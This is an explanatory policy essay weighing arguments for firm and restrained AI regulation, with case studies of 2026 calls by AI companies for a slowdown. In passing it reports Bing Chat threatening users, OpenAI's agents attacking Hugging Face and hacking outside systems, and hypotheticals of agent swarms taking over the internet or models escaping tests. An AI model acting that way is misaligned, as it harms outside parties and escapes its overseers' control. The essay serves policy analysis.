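An organisation's interests can explain why it makes an argument, but they don't show whether the argument is right. People who want firm action on AI mostly appeal to precaution, rights, consent and the conflict of interest in letting companies judge their own products. People who want restraint in regulation point to benefits lost through delay, badly designed rules, conflicting state laws, foreign rivals and developers' superior knowledge. Like companies, the White House often argues for restraint, and so do some academics.

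### Arguments for firm action

#### Precaution

According to the precautionary principle, governments shouldn't put off acting against a serious risk just because scientists are unsure how large it is. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI systems, gives three conditions for using the principle:

1. Scientists are uncertain about a possible harm.
2. The harm would be serious or irreversible.
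3. Doing nothing is riskier than taking proportionate preventive measures.

The superintelligence statement from the Future of Life Institute mentions the clearest example of an irreversible harm, human extinction.

An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, defends precaution with maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. Suppose the worst case without a licensing law is an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 10 million people, and the worst case with it is 100,000 deaths because a medicine is delayed. A government following maximin would pass the law, however unlikely the pandemic was.

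But a critic can imagine a terrible worst case for the law too. It might delay an AI system that would have stopped a natural pandemic from killing 20 million people, in which case maximin favours having no law. Supporters can reply that maximin is only for non-trivial risks whose probability nobody can estimate. *‘We simply do not know’* distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from ignorance, in which people can't say what the bad outcomes would be.

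Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of data. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), think that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI "is not meaningful" because there are no past cases. They argue that governments shouldn't act on such speculative estimates.

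The third condition is the hardest to meet. A government needs at least a rough comparison of the risks to know that doing nothing is riskier than acting, so precaution still requires estimates. Precaution is a better argument for measures that impose little burden, such as testing, than for a moratorium.

#### Rights

In its 2025 comment to the White House, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights listed wrongful arrests, denied loans and barriers to housing among the harms of AI, according to Carvão and colleagues. Rights groups argue that benefits to others can't outweigh some rights, so governments should stop or control uses of AI that violate those rights, even if the total benefits exceed the total harm.

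Suppose face recognition software helps the police solve 200 burglaries a year but leads to the arrest of two innocent people. Someone who only weighs total harms against total benefits might accept this. A rights group would reply that those two people shouldn't be harmed for everyone else's safety.

However, police officers also arrest innocent people without software. If relying on witnesses would have led to five wrongful arrests, banning the software would violate more people's rights. Human rights law also allows governments to restrict many rights, such as privacy, if the restriction is proportionate. Only a few rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute.

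Rights groups can answer that people also have a right to challenge a decision. A lawyer can question a witness, but may not be able to examine how a piece of software works if its maker keeps that secret. The Leadership Conference therefore wants enforceable bias audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants agencies to ask for public comments on such tools, partly to "weed out bogus products". The argument supports safeguards like these more clearly than bans, except for uses that no safeguard could make acceptable. The EU has put social scoring in that category.

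#### Consent

The Future of Life Institute made "strong public buy-in" one of its conditions for allowing superintelligence, and objects in its press release that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that developers test their models mainly just before release, so the public finds out what the tests missed and becomes the subject of an experiment. A doctor testing a new drug, by contrast, needs the volunteers' consent.

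Many people exposed to the risks of AI don't use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers agree on, cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI. It also acknowledges that much of the world has no part in the discussion about AI.

Taken literally, the demand for consent would forbid almost everything. If every pedestrian had to agree before a new car went on sale, a single refusal would stop it. Delay also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a treatment.

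Most supporters would probably be satisfied with collective consent, given through elected legislatures. If a legislature chooses light rules, the argument supports light rules. The argument is about who should decide, and it is strongest against a company that goes ahead before any legislature has decided. A legislature also can't consent for people in other countries, so the US Congress can't consent on behalf of people in Kenya.

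#### Conflicts of interest

In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report. A report would have helped other researchers, but it could also have embarrassed Microsoft. Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible danger can help the other side in a lawsuit.

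The argument from conflicts of interest is that somebody else should check a developer's decision that a model is safe enough to release, because the developer earns money by releasing it. That decision is partly a matter of judgement, and people tend to settle doubtful questions in their own favour.

But a conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false, and NGOs have interests of their own. The argument can still hold despite both points, because it only requires an outside check and doesn't exclude the company's evidence. Finding independent outsiders is a harder problem. Casper and colleagues cite research in which most of the computer science academics examined had at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies. They also complain about a 2024 article in which 17 researchers asked for strong evidence before any far-reaching regulation of AI. Five of the 17 had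 company ties that the article didn't disclose, and one was a vice president at Meta.

### Arguments for restraint

#### Benefits lost through delay

Andreessen Horowitz told the White House in 2025 that developers shouldn't face "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". The investment firm argues that AI will bring large benefits, that rules delay them, and that many of the feared harms haven't happened. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* recommends rules for particular uses of AI, along with ways to compensate people after they are harmed.

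Supporters of firm action often accept that the benefits of AI are large. The superintelligence statement begins by saying that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". But extinction would be permanent, unlike a delay. If AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, a one-year delay would lose 1% of them. Extinction would lose all of them, so the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one percentage point.

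This reply doesn't help the people who die during the year of delay. It also doesn't apply to most AI rules, which have nothing to do with extinction. Waiting for harm to happen is a reasonable policy if the harm is small, easy to notice and possible to compensate, like a wrongly refused loan, but a poor one for a pandemic.

#### Rules that age badly or protect large firms

Laws on frontier AI often apply only to models above a threshold, such as a set amount of training computation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball describes how quickly such thresholds go out of date. When he wrote in April 2025, developers were making their training methods about five times as efficient every year.

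Suppose training a model today takes ten times a law's computation threshold. A year later, a developer can train an equally capable model with twice the threshold, and after two years with 0.4 times the threshold, so the law no longer covers it, even if it is dangerous. Computation also gets cheaper, so small firms can afford to cross a threshold that lawmakers meant for large companies.

Small companies also suffer more from any fixed cost. If a required assessment costs $2 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $5 million spends 40%. True Ventures called mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups".

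To avoid some of these problems, lawmakers can let an agency update a threshold or exempt small firms. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends early action that regulators can scale up and adapt as conditions change. But a rule that an agency can change easily gives companies less certainty and gives lobbyists more opportunities to influence it. Ball would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of individual models. The argument against regulation is useful for identifying bad rules, but it doesn't show that having no rules is better.

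#### Conflicting state laws

In 2025, OpenAI warned the White House about a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation". Companies sell the same model in every American state, so they would rather follow one federal law than dozens of different state laws. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* reported more than 781 AI bills in state legislatures. The White House also wants a uniform federal framework that would override conflicting state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

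The number of bills exaggerates the problem, because most bills never become law. Different state laws also conflict only if one requires what another forbids. If one state requires a safety report every year and another requires one every three months, a company can satisfy both by reporting every three months.

Many NGOs want states to be free to experiment with AI rules. Since December 2025, the privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Congress overrides those laws without passing strong rules of its own, companies get uniform rules by having fewer duties.

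In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compromise in its blueprint for a federal law. The law would adopt the main parts of the frontier AI laws from California, New York and Illinois, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists independent audits, incident reports and liability among the proposal's elements. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety.

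This shows that the patchwork argument is compatible with fairly strict rules. The remaining dispute is whether the federal law should be a floor, which states can add to, or a ceiling, which they can't. A ceiling is simpler for companies, but it stops a state from reacting to a new danger while Congress is stuck. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that technology companies have lost fights over this issue in the Senate and in Connecticut.

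#### Rivals abroad

Many companies argue that strict rules at home would help China. They say that the country that leads in AI gains economic and military power, that strict rules slow domestic developers, and that foreign developers won't slow down with them. If all three claims are true, strict rules give power to a rival without making anyone safer. Ball thinks that "every month matters" in AI development and that one bad court ruling could delay American companies by much more than a month.

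The second claim is true of only some rules. A duty to report accidents, for example, barely slows a developer down. OpenAI's *Advancing AI Safety Through State and Federal Action* even uses the rivalry to argue for a federal testing framework, on the grounds that testing would help get advanced models to the government and its allies.

The third claim can become true because officials act on it. If American officials refuse to slow down because China won't, Chinese officials can say the same about America, and the two countries end up like the companies in the racing game. An agreement that both sides could verify might solve this, but Ball wrote in 2025 that there was no path to global governance of AI. He still supported diplomacy, and thought the US could make better use of a diplomatic opening if it already had working rules at home.

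#### What developers know

Developers know more about their models than officials do. Ball argues that regulators therefore find it hard not to defer to the companies they regulate. He also argues that governments struggle to recruit experts because their pay scales are fixed and their hiring is slow. He concludes that governments should leave much of the work to specialised private bodies.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes proposals based on nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Under these proposals, developers should have to prove that their models meet the regulator's standard, because they know more about the models. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Requiring proof reduces the government's problem but doesn't solve it, since someone still has to judge whether the safety case is sound.

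### The burden of proof

Suppose a company and an NGO agree that there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company thinks a government should block a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. The NGO thinks a developer should first have to show that its model is at least 95% likely to be safe. So the company thinks the model can go on sale and the NGO thinks it can't, even though they agree about the risk. They would also disagree about any other model that they agreed was between 5% and 50% likely to be dangerous.

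These thresholds can come from different views about which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *B* the benefit lost by blocking a safe one. On average, blocking the model does less damage than releasing it if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

which is the same as

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If releasing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the threshold is 5%.

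The burden of proof also affects how much anyone finds out. Under the company's rule, the developer can sell the model without any more tests, and a test could only hurt its case. Under the NGO's rule, the developer has to test. Suppose a test catches 60% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

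and the NGO would accept its release. A strict burden of proof is therefore not the same as a ban if good tests exist. For a danger that no test can detect, it works like one.

Some people disagree about what counts as evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI risk into their premises. It traces the disagreement about extinction between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to two premises: whether the arguments for the risk are testable, and whether they contradict themselves. Andreessen considers them untestable, while Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI system could escape onto the internet. Lowering the threshold wouldn't settle this dispute, because Andreessen gives the arguments so little weight.

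Officials can also assign the burden of proof without discussing it. *Regulating AI* (2026) finds that reports by American state policy committees often presented AI as unavoidable. The committees asked how to manage its risks and hardly considered slowing it down or refusing to use it. Industry also had a disproportionate influence on their work. The study suggests the precautionary principle instead, which would require the people who promote a technology to justify it first.

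### Whether demands for evidence serve delay

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to wait to regulate AI until they understood what risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. But Casper and colleagues argue that governments that demand too much evidence before they act may never get it.

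Public bodies and NGOs first argue that the existing evidence gives a distorted picture. Companies choose what to publish, and researchers find it easier to study what a chatbot says in a laboratory than what it does to a society. New kinds of disaster also leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart after launch in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect the warnings.

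Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it's a reason to pass process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence.

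They propose 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025 and the US only one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since adopted some of the others through SB 53.

The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent years asking for more research in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues print three statements that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to match them to their sources: a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter against SB 1047.

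The comparison shows that sincere and cynical demands for evidence can sound the same, but not that the demands about AI are cynical. By 1965, many studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas nobody has yet observed a catastrophe caused by loss of control of AI. A better test of sincerity is whether people who ask for evidence also support measures that would produce it. Newsom did when he signed SB 53 a year after his veto. A company that complained about missing evidence but opposed incident reports would fail.

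Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their own proposal. The first is that the paperwork would be too much for developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take even the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments. This reply is weaker for a new developer that has made no such promises. The second objection is that the reports would lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence.

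Ball is more sceptical about paperwork, and thinks more of it raises costs without settling what responsible use of AI looks like. But he is mostly writing there about businesses that use AI. He wants frontier developers to publish information about their models' risks and to let the government test models for national security dangers before release. He disagrees with supporters of regulation mainly about who should set and enforce the standards.

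### The case for private governance

Ball, who worked on the White House's AI Action Plan later in 2025, doesn't want a single government regulator. He worries that it would face pressure from groups whose income AI threatens, and that ordinary contact with the companies it oversees could lead it to serve them, even without corruption. He also doesn't want to leave frontier AI to the courts, where judges and juries without special expertise would write the first standards. According to most estimates he cites, only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% in the country's vaccine compensation programme.

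His alternative works like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private organisations to set safety standards.
2. A developer can choose one of them and apply for a certificate. Nobody has to take part.
3. The organisation audits the developer once a year and can withdraw the certificate.
4. While it is certified, nobody can sue the developer for injuries or losses that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
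5. The commission audits the private organisations and can revoke their licences.

Ball compares AI with the telephone network. If a criminal uses a phone to defraud people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball would still let people sue a developer whose model escaped from a test and harmed them.

Developers might choose the most lenient organisation. Banks did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis, when they chose and paid the agencies that rated their investments. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that if an organisation loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits, so careful developers would avoid a careless organisation. But this could also make the commission reluctant to revoke a licence. If one organisation had certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once.

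The organisations would also need experts, many of whom would come from the AI industry. Ball suggests making these experts sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. He acknowledges that one of his main inspirations was a paper co-written by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a company his scheme would cover.

Victims would lose the most. If a fraudster used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could sue the fraudster, if they could find him, but usually not the developer. Ball mentions some ways to limit this protection. It could end above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million, or courts could merely presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

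*The Conscience Fallacy* recommends nearly the reverse of that presumption. A developer that kept its methods secret would have to show that its model had not caused a reported harm. A developer that registered its training practices with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard. Both proposals reward developers for accepting outside checks, but Ball's would give them protection that they don't have today, while the one in *The Conscience Fallacy* would put a heavier burden on developers that refuse those checks. That burden could be unfair, because it's often impossible to prove that a model played no part in a harm.

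### Who brings evidence to American regulators

If companies ask for policy based on evidence, one might expect them to supply a lot of it. Tran and colleagues checked this by counting the sources in 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 dockets were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response.

The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also left out attachments and duplicates from mass campaigns. A language model then extracted the citations from the remaining comments. In a test on hand-labelled comments, it found about 80% to 90% of the citations, and a similar share of what it extracted was correct.

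Long comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression to compare comments of equal length. It also allows for the fact that some organisations commented more than once and that some dockets invite more citations than others. In simplified form, the model is

ln(expected citations) = 1.389 + *g* + 1.261 × (ln(word count) − average)

where *g* is a number for each type of sender, set to zero for businesses. At average length, a business comment therefore has e^1.389 ≈ 4 citations. Doubling the length of a comment multiplies its citations by about 2.4.

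| Sender | Citations compared with a business | Margin of error (95%) | Citations at average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | – | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

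The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance, but all four cited clearly more than businesses did.

The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Businesses mostly cited websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited about eight times as many research articles, and civil society organisations cited more of every kind of source. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses and over twice as many government documents. Tran and colleagues suspect that firms describe their experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. The figure for businesses alone therefore understates how much evidence the industry supplies.

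About half of the comments from businesses cited the business's own work at least once, which was not reliably different from other groups. Of the 779 commenters examined for self-citation, 38 made 55% of all such citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society organisations.

Tran and colleagues think the low number of citations "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. This slightly overstates the conflict, because the business group includes many kinds of firms besides AI developers, and the firms that cited little may not be the ones that asked for evidence. A company that reports how its own product works may also have nothing to cite. The results count against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

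Citing more sources doesn't make a comment right. The researchers didn't examine what each citation was for, so an NGO that cited ten weak studies would score higher than a company that cited one good one. They describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", meaning groups that widen the range of options for decision-makers, but their data don't record which policies a comment supports. A group can cite many kinds of sources in favour of a single policy.

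It is also unclear whether the citations had any effect. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Its author thinks agencies often cite comments to protect their rules in court.

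## When companies sound more alarmed than governments

Companies have sometimes warned of graver harm than governments have. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of researchers.

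The statement didn't include a proposal for any particular law. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The statement scores 2 on severity and 0 on the other four measures, using the 0 to 2 scale from the earlier worked example. A chief executive could therefore sign it without accepting any limit on his company.

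Governments took the warning fairly seriously at the time. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech that September. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three years later, the American president reacted very differently.

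### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, and said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

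On 8 September, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts, one of which had 172 million views. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030, and that executives speak more mildly to the press than in private.

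Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) came out four days later. He gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong.

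His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this by itself and called on governments to require it of other developers.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

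According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared system for testing models before release would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself, which he compares to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

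Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei the same day. Musk's support is less independent than it looks, since, as Berkowitz notes, Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Hassabis agreed too, but that Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the companies in the race.

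On 13 September, reporters asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about "things that won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He said "we could put guardrails", but talked mostly about staying ahead of China, because "whoever wins AI wins".

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still one of his advisers, asked why companies needed the government's approval to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He told them to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said he would rather discipline the industry through product liability than government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In October 2025, he had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture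 strategy based on fear-mongering".

Others shared the suspicion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for stopping open models and concentrating power in Anthropic. From the opposite political direction, Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, wanted Congress to act but not to "just do whatever the AI bros tell them to".

### Where the usual order reverses

The next table shows how the positions score on the scale from the worked example. The two companies' scores are based on what their leaders and staff asked for in September. Silence on a measure counts as 0.

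| | Severity | Range | Bindingness | Burden of proof | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fight for the Future | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Moratorium call | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sanders's bill | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| White House | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's score on bindingness depends on a post by its policy chief, Sarah Heck, who asked for a national law that requires testing and gives the government "the power to block the most advanced models that prove to be unsafe". Blocking a model is a stronger sanction than a fine. Amodei's essay alone would score 1, because he wants governments to require evaluators but names no penalty. Under Heck's wording, the government would also have to prove that a model is unsafe before blocking it.

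Altman was vaguer, welcoming a "federal framework" of safety standards without saying what should happen to a company that broke them. OpenAI's June blueprint, which included audits and liability, would score higher.

Fight for the Future wants strict regulation and wants companies to answer for past and future harm. Its statement is only a paragraph long and doesn't mention who should have to prove safety, so it scores below Anthropic on that measure.

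Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is stricter than the scale can show. The ban would be permanent, unlike the one the Future of Life Institute wants, so no amount of evidence could lift it. But superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and the bill's effect on today's hiring software or fraud would depend on what his proposed new federal department chose to regulate.

The White House gets a 1 for severity because Trump's officials took AI hacking seriously even while he dismissed the larger fears. Its actions have also been stronger than its stated position. The administration didn't want a law defining when it could block a model, but Parekh writes that in June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

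Both companies took a stronger position than the White House on severity and bindingness, and Anthropic also did on the burden of proof. Neither scored above the moratorium call on any measure. The usual order between NGOs and companies therefore mostly held, and only the order between companies and one government reversed. Sanders, who is also a public official, wanted much more than Amodei did.

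Europe and the companies also still disagreed on who should pay for harm. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will require manufacturers of defective products, including software, to compensate injured people, who won't have to prove negligence. Amodei's September essay included no comparable right, and Sacks came closer to the European approach than either company did.

### How much delay a lead can buy

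Amodei wants to slow down without giving up America's lead over China. This sets a limit on how much time his plan can gain. Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *r* of their normal speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. China catches up after

*L*/(1 − *r*) months

However much the Americans slow down, the delay they gain before China catches up can't exceed their lead. If the lead is nine months and the Americans work at half speed, China catches up after 18 months. By then the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress, so the delay is nine months. If they work at a quarter of their normal speed, China catches up after 12 months, in which the Americans make three months' worth of progress, and the delay is again nine months.

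Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to make AI safer. With a lead of nine months, the US could get that much time only if China slowed down too, either willingly or because it couldn't buy enough chips. This is probably why he calls for both international agreements and strict controls on chip exports.

The calculation assumes a country's lead is a single number. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei never establishes which capabilities the US must lead in, by how much or for how long. A country with a slightly worse model might have better factories or more energy. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the US would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh such advantages.

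### Three explanations for the companies' calls

Companies may have called for a slowdown because they know more about the danger than others do, because they need a rule that binds their rivals, or because they want to prevent a harsher law. More than one of these explanations can be true, and we would expect companies to behave differently under each.

| Explanation | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
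| They know more about the danger | Staff share the alarm, outsiders who see the evidence agree, and companies take costly precautions alone |
| They need a rule that binds rivals | Companies slow down little by themselves but support strict rules for everyone |
| They want to forestall harsher law | Warnings follow public pressure, and companies offer steps they can take back while seeking protection from stricter rules |

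#### Do they know more about the danger?

Employees' behaviour is fairly good evidence that the alarm is sincere. Coxon gave up his job, and the 1,386 people who signed the July statement asked for tools that could slow down their own employers. Most of them gain if their companies grow, so they had little financial reason to exaggerate.

Management didn't always act on what the staff knew. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman did put off OpenAI's IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions", which might have been costly, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors meanwhile. Anthropic went ahead with its own IPO. Karpf (2026), in *Who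 Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that he "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Independent evaluators give outsiders a chance to check what the companies know. In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

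METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. On that point, outsiders who had seen the evidence were slightly more worried than the company, which counts against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates. The review doesn't confirm Amodei's forecast about the internet, which concerns more capable models.

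Readers can't judge most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is consistent with wanting a slower race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would do the same. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had taken place. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which could plausibly be read in several ways.

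Amodei gives a good reason for outside checks. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him admitting that, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". With the redactions, Anthropic still had some choice over what to omit.

A further problem is that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

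Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects badly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and well-paid ones to depend on its investors. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who complains that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

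The comparison with Arthur Andersen looks too harsh so far, because METR's November findings include a disagreement with Anthropic that an evaluator under the company's control wouldn't have published. But Karpf is right that nothing obliges Anthropic to let METR stay. Independence also doesn't guarantee good tests. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence.

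The companies' better knowledge doesn't fully explain why the White House was less alarmed. Since early August, the government had run a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release, so some officials could see part of the evidence. Trump may have cared more about the race with China.

#### Do they need a rule that binds rivals?

If companies face the racing game described earlier, the answer to Sacks's question is that a company that slows down alone loses business. Amodei's plan fits this explanation well. Anthropic took the first step alone, and evaluators don't prevent it from building a better model. He left the limits on speed, which could cost far more, to agreements among companies and governments.

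The release dates fit too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind released new models within the next ten days. These dates are weak evidence about a slowdown, since models released in November were probably in development before September. Amodei also never promised to stop releasing models. He defined pacing as taking enough time to make them safe and letting outsiders confirm it.

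Like Anthropic's training delay in November, OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit the racing game. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, before its rivals had agreed to anything, and later paused training its most capable models. Both companies may have expected lawsuits and accidents to cost more than a short delay.

At the end of September, the companies got an accord with the White House instead of a binding rule. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". A company that needed a rule for its rivals should have found the accord disappointing, because there is no fine for breaking it. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that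 the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

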